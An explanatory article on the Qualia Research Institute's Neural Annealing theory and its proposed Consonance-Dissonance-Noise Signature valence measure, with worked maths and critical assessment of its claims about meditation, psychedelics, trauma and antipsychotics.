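# Neural Annealing and the Consonance-Dissonance-Noise Signature: the Qualia Research Institute's models of emotional change and valence

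## What are Neural Annealing and the Consonance-Dissonance-Noise Signature, and what were they built from?

Neural Annealing and the Consonance-Dissonance-Noise Signature (CDNS) are two linked proposals about the brain and emotion from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a research nonprofit in San Francisco that studies consciousness. According to Neural Annealing, emotional patterns change when an intense experience loosens the brain's settled patterns of activity and new ones form as the intensity fades, much as metal becomes less brittle when a smith heats it and lets it cool slowly. CDNS is meant to measure how pleasant a person's experience is from a brain scan, by splitting the activity into the brain's natural harmonics and calculating how they agree or clash.

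Both models draw on an earlier hypothesis, the Symmetry Theory of Valence (STV), which Michael Edward Johnson published in November 2016 in a short book, *Principia Qualia*. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The hypothesis is that the more symmetrical the exact mathematical description of an experience, the better the experience feels. The book inspired the founding of QRI two years later, according to QRI Wiki's *PrincipiaQualia*. In between, Andrés Gómez Emilsson, Johnson's co-founder, heard the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy speak at a conference on psychedelics and realized that her work on brain harmonics offered a way to quantify the theory. He presented CDNS in a talk on 7 June 2017. The written summary, Qualia Computing's *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), went online quickly so that its predictions would be on record before anyone ran the experiment.

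The annealing idea surfaced a year later. Johnson's *A Future for Neuroscience* (August 2018) mentions in passing an "annealing-like process" in brains that flip between two emotional "keys". Johnson spelled out the comparison with metal that December in *What is Love?*, an excerpt from a longer essay on the neuroscience of meditation. In this account, deep meditation reheats the brain, and romantic love may be what results when the brain anneals strongly in the presence of one particular person. Johnson presented the full theory in *Neural Annealing* (November 2019), whose acknowledgements credit Gómez Emilsson with first pointing Johnson to the term.

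### Annealing in metals and in computers

Bending or hammering cold metal makes it hard and brittle and leaves stresses inside it. To anneal it, a metalworker heats it above its recrystallization temperature, holds it there, and then cools it slowly. Qualia Computing's *Neural Annealing*, published when Johnson's essay came out, explains that heat lets the atoms break their bonds and that they find more stable arrangements as the metal cools. This removes the stresses, so the metal can bend again.

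Computer scientists borrowed the procedure for problems with far too many possible solutions to check one by one, such as finding a short delivery route through a hundred towns. Every candidate solution has a cost, which they call its energy, *E*. One can picture the costs as a landscape in which good solutions lie in valleys. A program that only ever walks downhill will stop in the first valley it comes to, even if a much deeper one lies over the next ridge. Simulated annealing gets round this by sometimes walking uphill. At each step the program proposes a small random change and works out the difference in cost, Δ*E*. If the change lowers the cost, the program accepts it. If the change raises the cost, the program accepts it with probability

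exp(−Δ*E*/*T*)

where *T* is a "temperature" that the programmer lowers as the search goes on. Take a change that would make the cost worse by 2. At *T* = 10 the probability is exp(−0.2), about 0.82, so the program accepts roughly four such changes in five and roams almost freely. At *T* = 0.5 it is exp(−4), about 0.018, or fewer than one in fifty. By then the search stays in whatever valley it has reached and works its way to the bottom. Lowering *T* slowly gives it a better chance of ending up in a deep valley, though in practice no guarantee of the deepest.

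Johnson suggests that brains, too, grow "hard and brittle" as internal stresses build up, and that periods of unusually intense neural activity, or high-energy states, release them. Both the 2018 excerpt and the 2019 essay introduce this as a useful metaphor, but the 2019 essay then makes the much stronger claim that the annealing cycle is "what emotional processing is". To describe a mechanism rather than a metaphor, the theory has to specify *E* and *T* by identifying what in the brain corresponds to the landscape and what corresponds to heat.

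### Priors, free energy and REBUS

Work by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, already offered a candidate for the landscape. His theory belongs to a family in which the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensations. Higher levels of the cortex send predictions down, and lower levels compare them with sensory input. The mismatch, called prediction error, travels back up and revises the guess. A prior is an expectation the brain holds before the data arrive. How far an error shifts a prior depends on the precision of each, which is roughly the brain's confidence in it (formally, the inverse of its variance).

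The quantity that all this activity reduces, in Friston's theory, is variational free energy. It has two parts:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

The first part is surprise, which is large when the sensory data *s* are improbable under the brain's model of the world. The second, *D*, measures how far the brain's current beliefs are from the best beliefs it could hold given those data. Since *D* is never negative, *F* is never smaller than the surprise, so a brain that keeps *F* low also keeps surprise low. *F* is not a physical energy. *Neural Annealing* treats free energy and surprise as equivalent, which omits *D* but is close enough for most purposes.

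*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) applied this theory to psychedelic drugs. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". Robin Carhart-Harris, a psychedelics researcher then at Imperial College London, had earlier proposed that these drugs make spontaneous brain activity more entropic, or less predictable, and experience correspondingly richer. The joint paper adds a mechanism, which starts with drugs such as LSD and psilocybin stimulating a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A. This receptor is especially common in the high-level cortex, on deep-lying cells that are thought to encode expectations. Stimulating it makes those cells more responsive to incoming errors, which amounts to lowering the precision of their priors. High-level beliefs, including beliefs about who one is, then have less influence, and signals from lower levels travel further up than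 usual.

One of the paper's examples is breathing walls, a classic effect of a moderate dose. In an illustration with invented numbers, the prior puts a wall's movement at 0 and noise in the visual system puts it at 10. If the prior has a precision of 9 and the noise a precision of 1, the weighted estimate is (9 × 0 + 1 × 10)/10 = 1, and the wall looks more or less still. If the prior's precision falls to 1, the estimate rises to 5.

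In this landscape, a confident belief is a steep-sided valley, and relaxing the belief makes the valley shallower. Carhart-Harris and Friston propose that psychedelics flatten the whole free-energy landscape, which lets the brain move more easily between states. As the drug wears off, the valleys steepen again, possibly in a different arrangement. They hope this could help in therapy, because in their view many psychiatric disorders rest on beliefs too entrenched to revise. They leave open exactly how the revision happens and how to measure it in the brain.

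In the paper's introduction, they also call the flattening "analogous to the phenomenon of simulated annealing", with increased neural excitability as the heating and the clearance of the drug as the cooling. Flattening has the same effect as heating in the acceptance rule, because dividing every Δ*E* by ten changes exp(−Δ*E*/*T*) as much as multiplying *T* by ten. The analogy is weaker at the end of the process, when the landscape in REBUS may have changed, whereas a simulated annealing program searches a fixed landscape.

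The annealing account of psychedelics was not Johnson's alone. Johnson's comparison with metal appeared in December 2018, about seven months before the REBUS paper, but *Neural Annealing* describes the idea as a natural implication of Carhart-Harris's earlier work and quotes the REBUS passage at length. Johnson extended the idea beyond drugs. Carhart-Harris and Friston do compare psychedelic states with meditation, but the heat in their model comes from a drug acting on a receptor. In Johnson's account, a bereavement, a wedding day or a piece of music can also supply it, and the cycle of heating, search and cooling is how a brain normally updates itself. Johnson also thought REBUS had not explained what this "energy" physically is, and proposed that it is activity that gathers in the brain's natural resonances. Johnson drew on Atasoy's work for these resonances, as Gómez Emilsson had.

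### The harmonics of the connectome

A guitar string tends to vibrate in shapes that fit its length, with one arch, two, three and so on. In *Human brain networks function in connectome-specific harmonic waves*, Atasoy, Donnelly and Pearson (2016) worked out the corresponding shapes for the connectome, the map of the brain's structural connections. They called these patterns connectome harmonics, while Johnson usually calls them connectome-specific harmonic waves.

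The Methods of a later paper set out the calculation in full. There Atasoy, Roseman and colleagues (2017), in *Connectome-harmonic decomposition of human brain activity reveals dynamical repertoire re-organization under LSD*, began with ordinary MRI scans, from which they modelled the surface of the cortex as a mesh of 20,484 points. Diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres from the way water moves along them, supplied the long-distance connections. They then wrote the connections as a matrix **A**, with a 1 wherever two points connect, whether as neighbours on the surface or through a fibre, and a 0 everywhere else, and averaged the matrix over ten people. From **A** they computed its graph Laplacian,

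Δ = **D**^(−1/2) (**D** − **A**) **D**^(−1/2)

where **D** lists how many connections each point has. Applied to a pattern of activity, the Laplacian registers how much each point differs from the points it connects to. The harmonics are its eigenvectors, the patterns ψ_k that it merely rescales:

Δψ_k = λ_k ψ_k

The eigenvalues λ_k of this Laplacian range from 0 to 2. They increase from coarse patterns that change gradually across the wiring to fine patterns that change between close neighbours.

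The harmonics depend on anatomy alone. Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen, comes in only at the next step, when each image *F* taken at time *t* becomes a weighted sum of harmonics:

*F*(*t*) = α₁(*t*)ψ₁ + α₂(*t*)ψ₂ + … + αₙ(*t*)ψₙ

The weight α_k is the sum of the point-by-point products of the image and the harmonic. Atasoy and colleagues define the power of a harmonic as the size of its weight, |α_k(*t*)|, and its energy as |α_k(*t*)|²λ_k².

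A "brain" of three points in a row, with the middle one connected to both ends, is small enough to work through by hand. Let the activity at the three points be 3, 0 and 1.

| Harmonic | Pattern over the three points | λ | α | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one sign | 0.5, 0.71, 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One end against the other | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0.5, −0.71, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

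Multiplying each pattern by its α and adding the three gives back 3, 0, 1. The even and alternating patterns have the same power, but the even one has no energy and the alternating one has nearly all of it. Energy in Atasoy's sense therefore weights fine patterns far more heavily than coarse ones. It differs from Friston's free energy and from what Johnson generally means by energy, which is the level of neural excitation or firing. *Neural Annealing* switches between these senses, so the reader has to check each time which one is meant.

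A high-frequency harmonic in this work is one with fine spatial detail, just as a finely striped cloth has a higher spatial frequency than a broadly striped one. Atasoy and colleagues warn against confusing this with frequency in time, although their theory predicts that finer patterns also oscillate faster. The decomposition treats each fMRI image separately and does not measure how fast anything oscillates.

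The method's name also doesn't match how the LSD study used it. The connectome came from ten people in a public dataset, not from the people who took the drug. *A Future for Neuroscience* describes calculating the resonances of "a given brain", which the method allows, but the 2017 results came from applying one average set of harmonics to everybody.

### The Symmetry Theory of Valence

Harmonics describe what a brain is doing, but QRI needs STV to explain how that activity feels. STV began with Johnson's complaint in *Principia Qualia* that neuroscience had found regions that contribute to pleasure but couldn't state what makes a region a "pleasure center". Johnson wanted something more like an equation. He started from a premise he calls qualia formalism, which holds that for any conscious experience there exists a mathematical object isomorphic to it, meaning that the object exactly mirrors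 the structure of the experience. This was inspired by integrated information theory, which attempts to derive such an object for any conscious system. Johnson adopted the theory's goal without vouching for its equations. He also assumes that the object has a rich structure and that valence is a definite quantity that one can in principle measure.

If all that is true, some property of the object must correspond to pleasantness, and Johnson hypothesizes that it is symmetry. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a thing unchanged. A square has eight (four rotations, including the one that does nothing, and four reflections), while a rectangle with unequal sides has only four. Johnson's main argument is that valence and symmetry are alike, since valence seems to be a global, simple and basic feature of an experience, and symmetry is that sort of feature in a mathematical object. This rules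 out some candidates, but other properties, such as the object's overall size, are also global and simple.

Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object for a single human experience. In a 2023 paper written after he left the institute and quoted on QRI Wiki, Johnson takes the number of an object's symmetries as the standard measure of its symmetry, but concedes that calculating it exactly may be impossible for the foreseeable future. A single point out of place is enough to break a symmetry. STV therefore needs a practical substitute for this measure, and the 2016 book already contained a hint of one. It pairs pleasant, unpleasant and neutral experience with symmetry, antisymmetry and asymmetry, and illustrates them with a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise.

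### How the parts fit together

STV is a claim about what pleasure is. CDNS is a proposed way to measure pleasure from the consonance, dissonance and noise among a brain's harmonics. Neural Annealing is an account of how a brain comes to have more or less pleasure.

Each link between them requires a further assumption. Linking STV to CDNS requires assuming that consonance among harmonics tracks the symmetry of the unseen mathematical object. In *Quantifying Bliss*, Gómez Emilsson defends this assumption by arguing that harmony is symmetry over time, but that argument fits poorly with harmonics whose order is spatial. If the assumption is false, CDNS could measure the wrong thing even if STV is true. CDNS might also predict mood quite well for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

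Valence and annealing connect in the middle of Johnson's five-step cycle, where the brain settles into a new arrangement. Johnson holds that this settling lowers prediction error and the dissonance among the harmonics at the same time. Friston's theory gives a reason to expect the drop in prediction error but not the drop in dissonance, and ordinary life suggests that one can happen without the other. For example, a widow who stops expecting to hear her husband's key in the door has a more accurate model of the world, but she may feel worse as a result.

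## How is annealing supposed to explain meditation, psychedelics and therapy?

Johnson's cycle starts when a brain's expectations stop fitting the world. Suppose a woman's husband leaves her. Her expectations about the evening, the weekend and her old age all begin to fail. In Johnson's account, these errors increase the activity in her brain, and a disproportionate share of that activity goes into the harmonics. Once the activity crosses a threshold, the brain enters a high-energy state and its usual patterns weaken. Johnson calls this entropic disintegration. The brain then tries out other arrangements, partly at random, until it finds one that produces fewer errors given what she now knows. As activity slowly returns to normal, parts of the new arrangement remain. As her life keeps changing, the new expectations go out of date and errors start to build up again.

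*Neural Annealing* gives no value or unit for the threshold, but it does explain that the search ends because the new predictions have become good enough to absorb the excess activity. A brain that goes too long without this process accumulates what Johnson calls technical debt, a programming term he uses for old networks twisted to accommodate new facts. He thinks people who haven't had an intense experience for some time go looking for one, sometimes in destructive ways.

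### Energy sinks

Most surprises don't push the brain into a high-energy state. When a door slams, for example, the brain attributes the noise to the wind and the jolt of activity dies away. Johnson explains this with energy sinks, which are top-down predictive models that absorb activity once it fits a pattern they cover. It would be impractical for a brain in a noisy world to rebuild itself at every jolt, so the sinks keep it in low-energy states most of the time.

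Activity can get past the sinks in three ways. First, a bereavement, a rejection, falling in love or a bite from a strange animal may switch the sinks off, through what Johnson supposes is an evolved gate. Second, a horror film, boot camp or a wedding day may supply energy faster than the sinks can absorb it. Third, the activity may be what Johnson calls semantically neutral energy, which has no strong tie to any thought, emotion or perception. No prediction matches it, so no sink absorbs it, and it can keep building.

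The essay offers no way to tell from a brain recording whether a sink has switched off or merely has too much to absorb. Other researchers share the idea that upheaval opens the brain to change. *The entropic brain today* (Carhart-Harris, 2026) summarizes a model of "pivotal mental states", in which stress or adversity makes the brain unusually changeable so that a person can adapt quickly to a serious threat. This model closely resembles Johnson's gate but doesn't include sinks or harmonics.

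### Meditation, music and psychedelics

Johnson assumes that signals from the senses mostly excite the brain and that predictions from higher levels mostly inhibit it. A meditator who notes each sensation before the mind has labelled it therefore adds excitation and removes inhibition. With enough skill and time, the excess excitation grows until it breaks down settled patterns. Because this excitation carries no meaning, Johnson expects it to behave like the vibration in a struck tuning fork, which quickly dies down to the fork's own note. It would collect in the brain's harmonics, and as the brain cooled, a consonant subset of them would grow stronger. QRI holds that harmony in the brain is pleasure, so years of practice should make a meditator's experience more pleasant. Johnson also considers meditation the healthiest kind of annealing, since it takes less total energy and disturbs less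 of the brain's fine detail.

Meditation can be explained without the harmonics. *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* builds on Friston's theory and shares the REBUS view that meditation relaxes the precision of high-level beliefs. Evidence that a meditator had become more flexible would support both that account and Johnson's.

In Johnson's account, some of music's patterns match the brain's harmonics, which lets energy accumulate, but music is too irregular for the listener to predict fully. He expects the most powerful music to layer many motifs, because each brain region has its own resonances and a simple tone would reach few of them. The account has a gap, because connectome harmonics are spatial patterns, and the claim that a song "hits" one needs a measurement of how fast that harmonic oscillates.

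Johnson offers only preliminary notes on psychedelics. He suggests that the drugs may disable the sinks, or overload them by raising the baseline rate of firing. He defines a psychedelic as anything that makes semantically neutral energy accumulate, which would include some modern art. He guesses that MDMA also works like a metronome, giving a common beat to brain regions that have stopped communicating.

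At least one recent model conflicts with the idea that psychedelics disable sinks. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* uses simulated networks to explore the hypothesis that these drugs push the waking cortex towards dreaming, in which top-down signals drive activity more strongly than usual. If that is right, predictions under psychedelics generate activity instead of absorbing it. The model also conflicts with REBUS, which likewise gives high-level predictions less influence during a trip.

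### Depression, trauma and therapy

Johnson sorts depression by how intense and how pleasant a person's states are. Some depressed people have no high-energy states at all, so nothing gets repaired and their emotional life goes flat. Others have intense states that are mostly negative, and each one entrenches hopelessness further. In bipolar depression, intense highs and lows alternate, and the patterns that last are the ones both extremes reinforce. Johnson thinks this makes a person's stories about life more dramatic. He also suspects that highly neurotic people have strong sinks around the harmonics, which would stop neutral energy from building up.

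Johnson applies this idea to transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which treats depression with magnetic pulses through the skull. He proposes replacing short, strong bursts with gentler, rhythmic stimulation over longer periods, perhaps with music. This would keep the brain above its "recrystallization temperature" for longer and give it time to reorganize.

His simple account of trauma is that a terrible event pushes the brain into a high-energy state full of fear, and the fear sets as the brain cools. This explains why post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is so persistent, and it suggests treating it by heating the brain again in better circumstances to anneal over the old pattern.

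This account doesn't explain why many patients go numb. Johnson had read a review by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander of *The Body Keeps the Score*, Bessel van der Kolk's book on PTSD, which describes patients who feel cut off from their bodies and can't recognize a key by touch. He therefore added another account, based on the harmonics. Coarse harmonics span the brain and carry simple emotional information, which acts as a set of priors. Fine harmonics stay within a region and handle details. Regions communicate through the coarse harmonics by injection locking, in which one oscillator pulls another into step.

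When something goes badly wrong in one region, the brain may protect the rest by weakening the coarse harmonics. It may also shift regions to frequencies that don't easily lock together, ideally in the golden ratio of about 1.618, which no simple fraction approximates well. Each change makes the other harder to reverse, and Johnson calls the result trauma. Therapy would work by restoring communication between regions. Johnson's examples include yoga, massage, neurofeedback and EMDR, in which patients move their eyes from side to side while recalling the trauma. All could plausibly do this, but they come from the same book review that prompted the theory, so their fit with the theory is only a weak test of it.

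The two accounts can also lead to opposite predictions. Johnson writes that strong emotions such as anger probably add huge amounts of energy to the coarse harmonics, yet he expects traumatized people to have less energy there. Many people with PTSD are often angry or frightened, so a scan might show more or less of this energy depending on how the patient felt that day.

### Why the cooling period matters

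Johnson argues that what is on a person's mind as the brain settles constrains which patterns form, much as iron that cools next to a magnet can come out magnetized. Most annealing is therefore annealing *to* something, such as a lover, a philosophy, or the crowd at a concert or religious service. He advises caution with drugs that leave a hangover, since low mood during the cooling could make the result worse. Gómez Emilsson recommends against using psychedelics that cause nausea and cramps as therapeutic aids, in case the nausea becomes part of the pattern.

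Academic researchers have reached a similar view of context. In *On the meaning of “plasticity” in neuroscience and mental health research*, Carhart-Harris, Zeifman and colleagues (2026) distinguish plasticity in the everyday sense, changeability, from the brain changes neuroscientists usually measure under that name. Many of those changes accompany learning, and learning can entrench a bad habit, as it does in chronic pain and addiction. In Johnson's terms, a marker of "plasticity" may reflect cooling when researchers think it shows heating. Carhart-Harris and colleagues argue that whether a changeable period helps or harms depends on the conditions around it, and they favour support that doesn't impose particular meanings on the patient.

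The speed of cooling should matter too, as it does in metals and in simulated annealing. Johnson applies this idea to antipsychotics in the essay's most dangerous claim. He describes them as anti-psychedelics that cool the brain quickly and unevenly and may warp it in subtle ways, and says QRI strongly believes they are more dangerous than people commonly realize. He gives no data. Carhart-Harris does report that antipsychotics lower the entropy of brain activity, which fits the label "anti-psychedelics" but isn't evidence of harm.

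The clinical evidence that antipsychotics help is strong. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 trials in schizophrenia, Stefan Leucht and colleagues found that 27% of patients on antipsychotics relapsed within a year, against 64% of those on placebo. The drugs can have serious side effects, including weight gain and movement disorders, and a subtle warping wouldn't show up in relapse rates. Still, a patient who stopped treatment because of this analogy would give up a large, measured benefit to avoid a harm that nobody has shown. Researchers could test the general idea more safely with psychedelics, because drugs that block the 5-HT2A receptor can cut a trip short. A trial could compare the lasting effects of abrupt and gradual endings, though an abrupt ending also shortens the time spent "hot".

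### What the theory predicts

Some of Johnson's expectations are specific enough to check.

| Expectation | How one could check it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially less energy in low-frequency harmonics after trauma | Harmonic analysis of fMRI scans | Harmonics |
| Substantially more energy there during therapeutic psychedelic use, such as MDMA therapy, and during psychological integration | The same, before and during treatment | Harmonics |
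| Weaker injection locking in heavily traumatized people, recovering after MDMA therapy (Gómez Emilsson's suggestion) | Recordings fast enough to follow oscillations | Harmonics that oscillate |
| Music with strong low-frequency rhythms, or stimulation at about 3–6 Hz, helps emotional integration | Comparison with other music or frequencies | A link between coarse patterns and slow rhythms |
| Longer, rhythmic TMS works better for depression than short bursts | Randomized trial | Time spent "hot", and partly harmonics |
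| More vivid visuals during a trip go with less annealing | Ratings on the day and at follow-up | A limited supply of energy |

The predictions about low-frequency harmonics matter most because REBUS doesn't make them. Evidence that psychedelics loosen beliefs supports Johnson's model only as much as it supports Carhart-Harris and Friston's. More varied brain activity is even weaker evidence because several models of psychedelics predict it, as *A Regional Dopamine-Serotonin Control Model of Conscious State* (2025) points out.

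Under Carhart-Harris's own hypothesis, psychedelics should mainly bring out finer, higher-frequency harmonics. This prediction and Johnson's could both be true, because Johnson doesn't say whether he means the absolute amount of low-frequency energy or its share of the total. If a drug raised coarse activity from 10 to 12 and fine activity from 10 to 20, the coarse share would fall from 50% to 37.5% even though the coarse amount had risen. Researchers would have to choose between these measures before looking at the data.

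### What is the energy?

*Neural Annealing* uses "energy" for the rate of neural firing, for prediction error and for power in the harmonics. These three quantities can change independently. When an expected phone call never comes, the prediction error can be large even though there was no sound. Hard mental arithmetic takes effort without causing surprise. Harmonic energy can also fall sharply while total activity stays the same. By Atasoy's formula, the three-point brain with activity of 3, 0 and 1 has a harmonic energy of 18. Changing the activity to 1, 2 and 1 keeps the total at 4 but lowers the harmonic energy to about 0.7.

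None of the three is sufficient by itself. If energy means firing, the brain's energy consumption should show which experiences anneal it. One reader objected under the essay that the brain seems to consume less energy during sleep, which Johnson thinks may be a natural annealing process, and more during chess, which nobody proposes as one. Studies that Carhart-Harris reviews also suggest that general arousal isn't what loosens the brain, since psilocybin and LSD raised brain entropy in them but the stimulants methylphenidate and methamphetamine did not.

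Prediction error fits the break-up but not meditation, because an error is always about something, such as a key that didn't turn in the lock, while the semantically neutral energy attributed to meditation is by definition about nothing. Harmonic power fits meditation, but a harmonic can gain power without becoming less stable, and Johnson doesn't explain why more power should weaken settled patterns.

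Johnson also confuses energy with heat. In simulated annealing, energy is a solution's height in the landscape, and temperature is how freely the search moves. Prediction error corresponds to energy, but in the first step of Johnson's cycle it builds up and acts as heat.

The model can still work if one keeps these separate and adds a rule to connect them. The rule could be that prolonged error makes neurons more excitable, which loosens settled patterns until the errors fall and the brain cools. This proposal is coherent, and is roughly REBUS with life events in place of the drug. But Johnson doesn't give such a rule, and the harmonics would still have no role in it unless someone showed that the activity gathers in them.

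Without measurements, the theory can accommodate almost any outcome. If someone feels better after taking LSD, the explanation is that the brain settled into a better arrangement. If they feel worse, the context was bad or the cooling was too fast. If nothing changes, Johnson suggests that the search failed and the brain returned to its earlier state. Someone who never reaches a high-energy state must have strong sinks, and the evidence for the sinks is that they never reached one. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure the sinks and record the context beforehand, then predict who will change and in which direction.

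Readers had trouble with the essay too. Johnson reposted it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, where a user nominated it for the *2019 Review*, a vote on that year's best posts. The nominator thought there was a 90% chance that it made very little sense, but wanted someone to engage with it critically. The vote covered 116 posts and drew 88 voters, and the essay did not make the top 15 in the ranking by the site's established users. The nominator still could not finish it and opposed including it in the resulting book. Another reader said the model had helped them think about their Zen practice.

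In a later forum thread, a commenter quoted an anonymous person who thought the essay made some sense and seemed to generate specific new predictions, but that nearly everything sensible in it came from predictive processing, with an unclear link to STV. That seems right. Without STV, the theory would lose little besides its claim that annealing towards consonance feels good. Even its account of trauma as lost communication depends only on the harmonics, not on the idea that symmetry is pleasure.

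### Later versions

Johnson later revised the account of what makes a brain "hard and brittle". A 2019 endnote had suggested that tense muscles regulate slow waves in the body and brain, and that muscle tension should therefore change significantly after a break-up. *Principles of Vasocomputation* (2023) places the stress in the blood vessels, giving it a physical location that the metal analogy did not provide. Johnson proposes that smooth muscle in the vessel walls can clench and hold nearby neural patterns in place, and that a clench that lasts long enough becomes an entrenched expectation.

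Clinical researchers have also connected bodily tension with fixed patterns in the mind. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* describes cancer patients' bracing and guarding as habits entrenched by years of illness and treatment. It proposes teaching patients body awareness before they take the drug, so that they can use this awareness while the habits are easier to change. *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation* applies similar ideas to people whom trauma has left with divided personalities, and warns that psychedelics might destabilize them as well as help them integrate. Both papers draw on Carhart-Harris's work on canalization, the process by which a pattern of thought or behaviour becomes resistant to change. Canalization covers much of what Johnson means by annealing into a bad pattern, without requiring harmonics.

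Later work also uses the concept of temperature, though not always in Johnson's sense. *A Coherence–Dissipation Framework for Brain Dynamics and Consciousness* compares deep meditation, in which the brain's "effective neural temperature" falls below a critical point, to a material becoming superconducting. In Johnson's account, meditation heats the brain. The newer paper's temperature is a modelling analogy, so the two accounts don't yet contradict each other about anything measurable. The Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets, provides a more concrete candidate for the brain's temperature. One study that Carhart-Harris cites found a higher Ising temperature in brain scans under LSD.

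That might provide a way to measure the heating, but the theory also requires changes that last after the brain cools. *Neuroplasticity and Psychedelics* (2024) reports that few human studies have looked for structural changes after a psychedelic, and that their results are inconsistent.

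## How would one calculate from its harmonics how pleasant a brain state is?

CDNS starts where Atasoy's method ends, with a list of the harmonics in a brain scan and the power of each. Gómez Emilsson's 2017 algorithm turns that list into three spectra, for consonance, dissonance and noise. Qualia Computing gives the steps in this order:

1. Work out which harmonics are present and how strong each one is. Any activity that the harmonics can't account for is noise.
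2. Compare every pair of harmonics. If their frequencies lie within a "critical band" of each other, count the pair as dissonant, weighted by the power of the weaker one.
3. Subtract the dissonance from all the interactions that could have existed. What remains is consonance.

The first step requires choosing which harmonics to keep. A brain modelled as *n* points has *n* harmonics, which together reproduce any pattern of activity exactly, as the three harmonics of the three-point brain reproduced 3, 0, 1. The noise is therefore zero unless a researcher leaves some harmonics out, most naturally the finest. If one keeps just the first two in the three-point brain, the "noise" is the entire alternating pattern, which has as much power as the even one. Gómez Emilsson doesn't say which harmonics to leave out.

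### Where the critical band comes from

The second step borrows from the study of hearing. When two tones of nearly equal frequency sound together, they drift in and out of step. The mathematics is a school identity:

sin(2π*f*₁*t*) + sin(2π*f*₂*t*) = 2 cos(π|*f*₁ − *f*₂|*t*) sin(π(*f*₁ + *f*₂)*t*)

The right-hand side is a single tone at the average frequency whose loudness pulses |*f*₁ − *f*₂| times a second. Tones at 440 and 444 Hz produce four beats a second, which sounds like a slow wobble. At about 15 to 100 beats a second, the wobble becomes a buzz called roughness. The 19th-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that consonance is the absence of roughness, and thought 33 beats a second sounded worst, as McBride (2025) recounts in *Musical consonance*.

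Whether people hear beats depends on the anatomy of the ear. Each hair cell in the inner ear responds to a range of frequencies, and people have trouble separating two tones that fall within the same range. The width of that range, called the critical band, is about 100 Hz for low tones and 400–500 Hz for tones around 4,000 Hz.

In 1965 Reinier Plomp and Willem Levelt asked volunteers to rate pairs of pure tones. Dissonance was lowest when the tones were identical, peaked at a gap of about a quarter of the critical band, and then fell away. Sethares (1994), in *Adaptive tunings for musical scales*, fitted a formula to these ratings. With *f* as the lower frequency and Δ*f* as the gap, the dissonance of a pair is

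min(*p*₁, *p*₂) × [exp(−3.5*s*Δ*f*) − exp(−5.75*s*Δ*f*)], where *s* = 0.24/(0.021*f* + 19)

The 1994 paper multiplies the strengths of the two tones, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Sethares later used the smaller strength instead, because the weaker tone limits how strongly a pair can beat. endolith documents this change in *Sethares dissmeasure function in Python*. CDNS also uses the smaller strength.

The formula gives sensible answers for sound. Two pure tones of strength 1 at 500 and 530 Hz, about a semitone apart, score 0.18, close to the maximum. Tones at 500 and 1,000 Hz, an octave apart, score less than a millionth.

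### An example with three harmonics

As an invented example, suppose a brain state has harmonics at 10, 11 and 20 Hz, with powers of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. Adding the weaker power in each pair gives a total of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2 for all possible interactions.

Rule A counts a pair as dissonant if their frequencies differ by less than 20% of the lower one. *The Dissonance Curve and Applet* gives a similar rule of thumb for sound, in which the rough region ends at about 6/5 of the lower tone. Rule B uses Sethares's curve.

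| Pair | Gap | Weaker power | Dissonance under Rule A | Dissonance under Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 Hz | 1 Hz | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| 10 and 20 Hz | 10 Hz | 0.3 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 11 and 20 Hz | 9 Hz | 0.3 | 0 | 0.045 |

Under Rule A, dissonance is 0.6 and consonance is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. Rule B reverses the order, so the octave scores three times as badly as the two close neighbours.

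The scores under Rule B look small because the curve never rises above about 0.18. Rescaling the curve so that the worst possible gap counts as 1 happens to bring the total dissonance to 0.60, the same as under Rule A, but the dissonance has a different source. Under Rule A, silencing the 20 Hz harmonic would leave the dissonance at 0.6 and remove all the consonance. Under the rescaled Rule B, it would cut the dissonance to 0.09 and leave most of the consonance.

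Rule B gives this odd result because it applies the formula far outside the range of its data. The lowest base tone in Sethares's curves is 125 Hz. For a base tone of 10 Hz, the formula puts the most dissonant gap at about 18 Hz, so dissonance is still rising at the octave, where the gap is 10 Hz. Rule A ranks the octave as a musician would, but it is also based on hearing. Harmonics at 10 and 11 Hz would beat once a second, and in sound a pulse that slow isn't rough and can even be pleasant.

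Nobody has measured a critical band for brain harmonics, or shown that there is one. Gómez Emilsson suggests that dissonance may be easier to calculate in a brain than in sound, because the ear processes sound before it affects the brain's harmonics. But that processing creates the critical band. The cortex has no hair cells, so something else there would have to make close frequencies clash, and Gómez Emilsson doesn't identify it.

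The borrowed theory is also less certain than its formula makes it seem. McBride points out that Plomp and Levelt based their curves on about ten listeners per data point and never reported which critical-band values they used. The early experimenters asked people about dissonance rather than roughness, so it may be circular to say that roughness causes dissonance. Learned taste and a preference for tones whose overtones line up remain serious rival explanations of consonance.

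### Consonance as the remainder

Consonance is what remains after the other steps, so errors in those steps also affect it. If a researcher widened the band in Rule A enough to include the 11 and 20 Hz pair, the calculation would count 0.3 of consonance as dissonance, even though the brain had not changed.

Subtraction also can't identify musical harmony. For pure tones, Plomp and Levelt's curve falls smoothly, with no dip at the octave. Sethares gets dips near simple ratios such as 2:1 and 3:2 only by giving each note several overtones. If each brain harmonic has a single frequency, as in the example, any two that are far apart in frequency count as consonant.

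This conflicts with Johnson's account of trauma in *Neural Annealing*, in which brain regions may shift to frequencies in the golden ratio so that they stop communicating. Harmonics at 10 and 16.18 Hz are in that ratio, and their combined pattern never exactly repeats. Yet the gap between them is 62% of the lower frequency, so Rule A counts the pair as fully consonant. Rule A could therefore score a brain as happy even though its regions had stopped communicating in this way.

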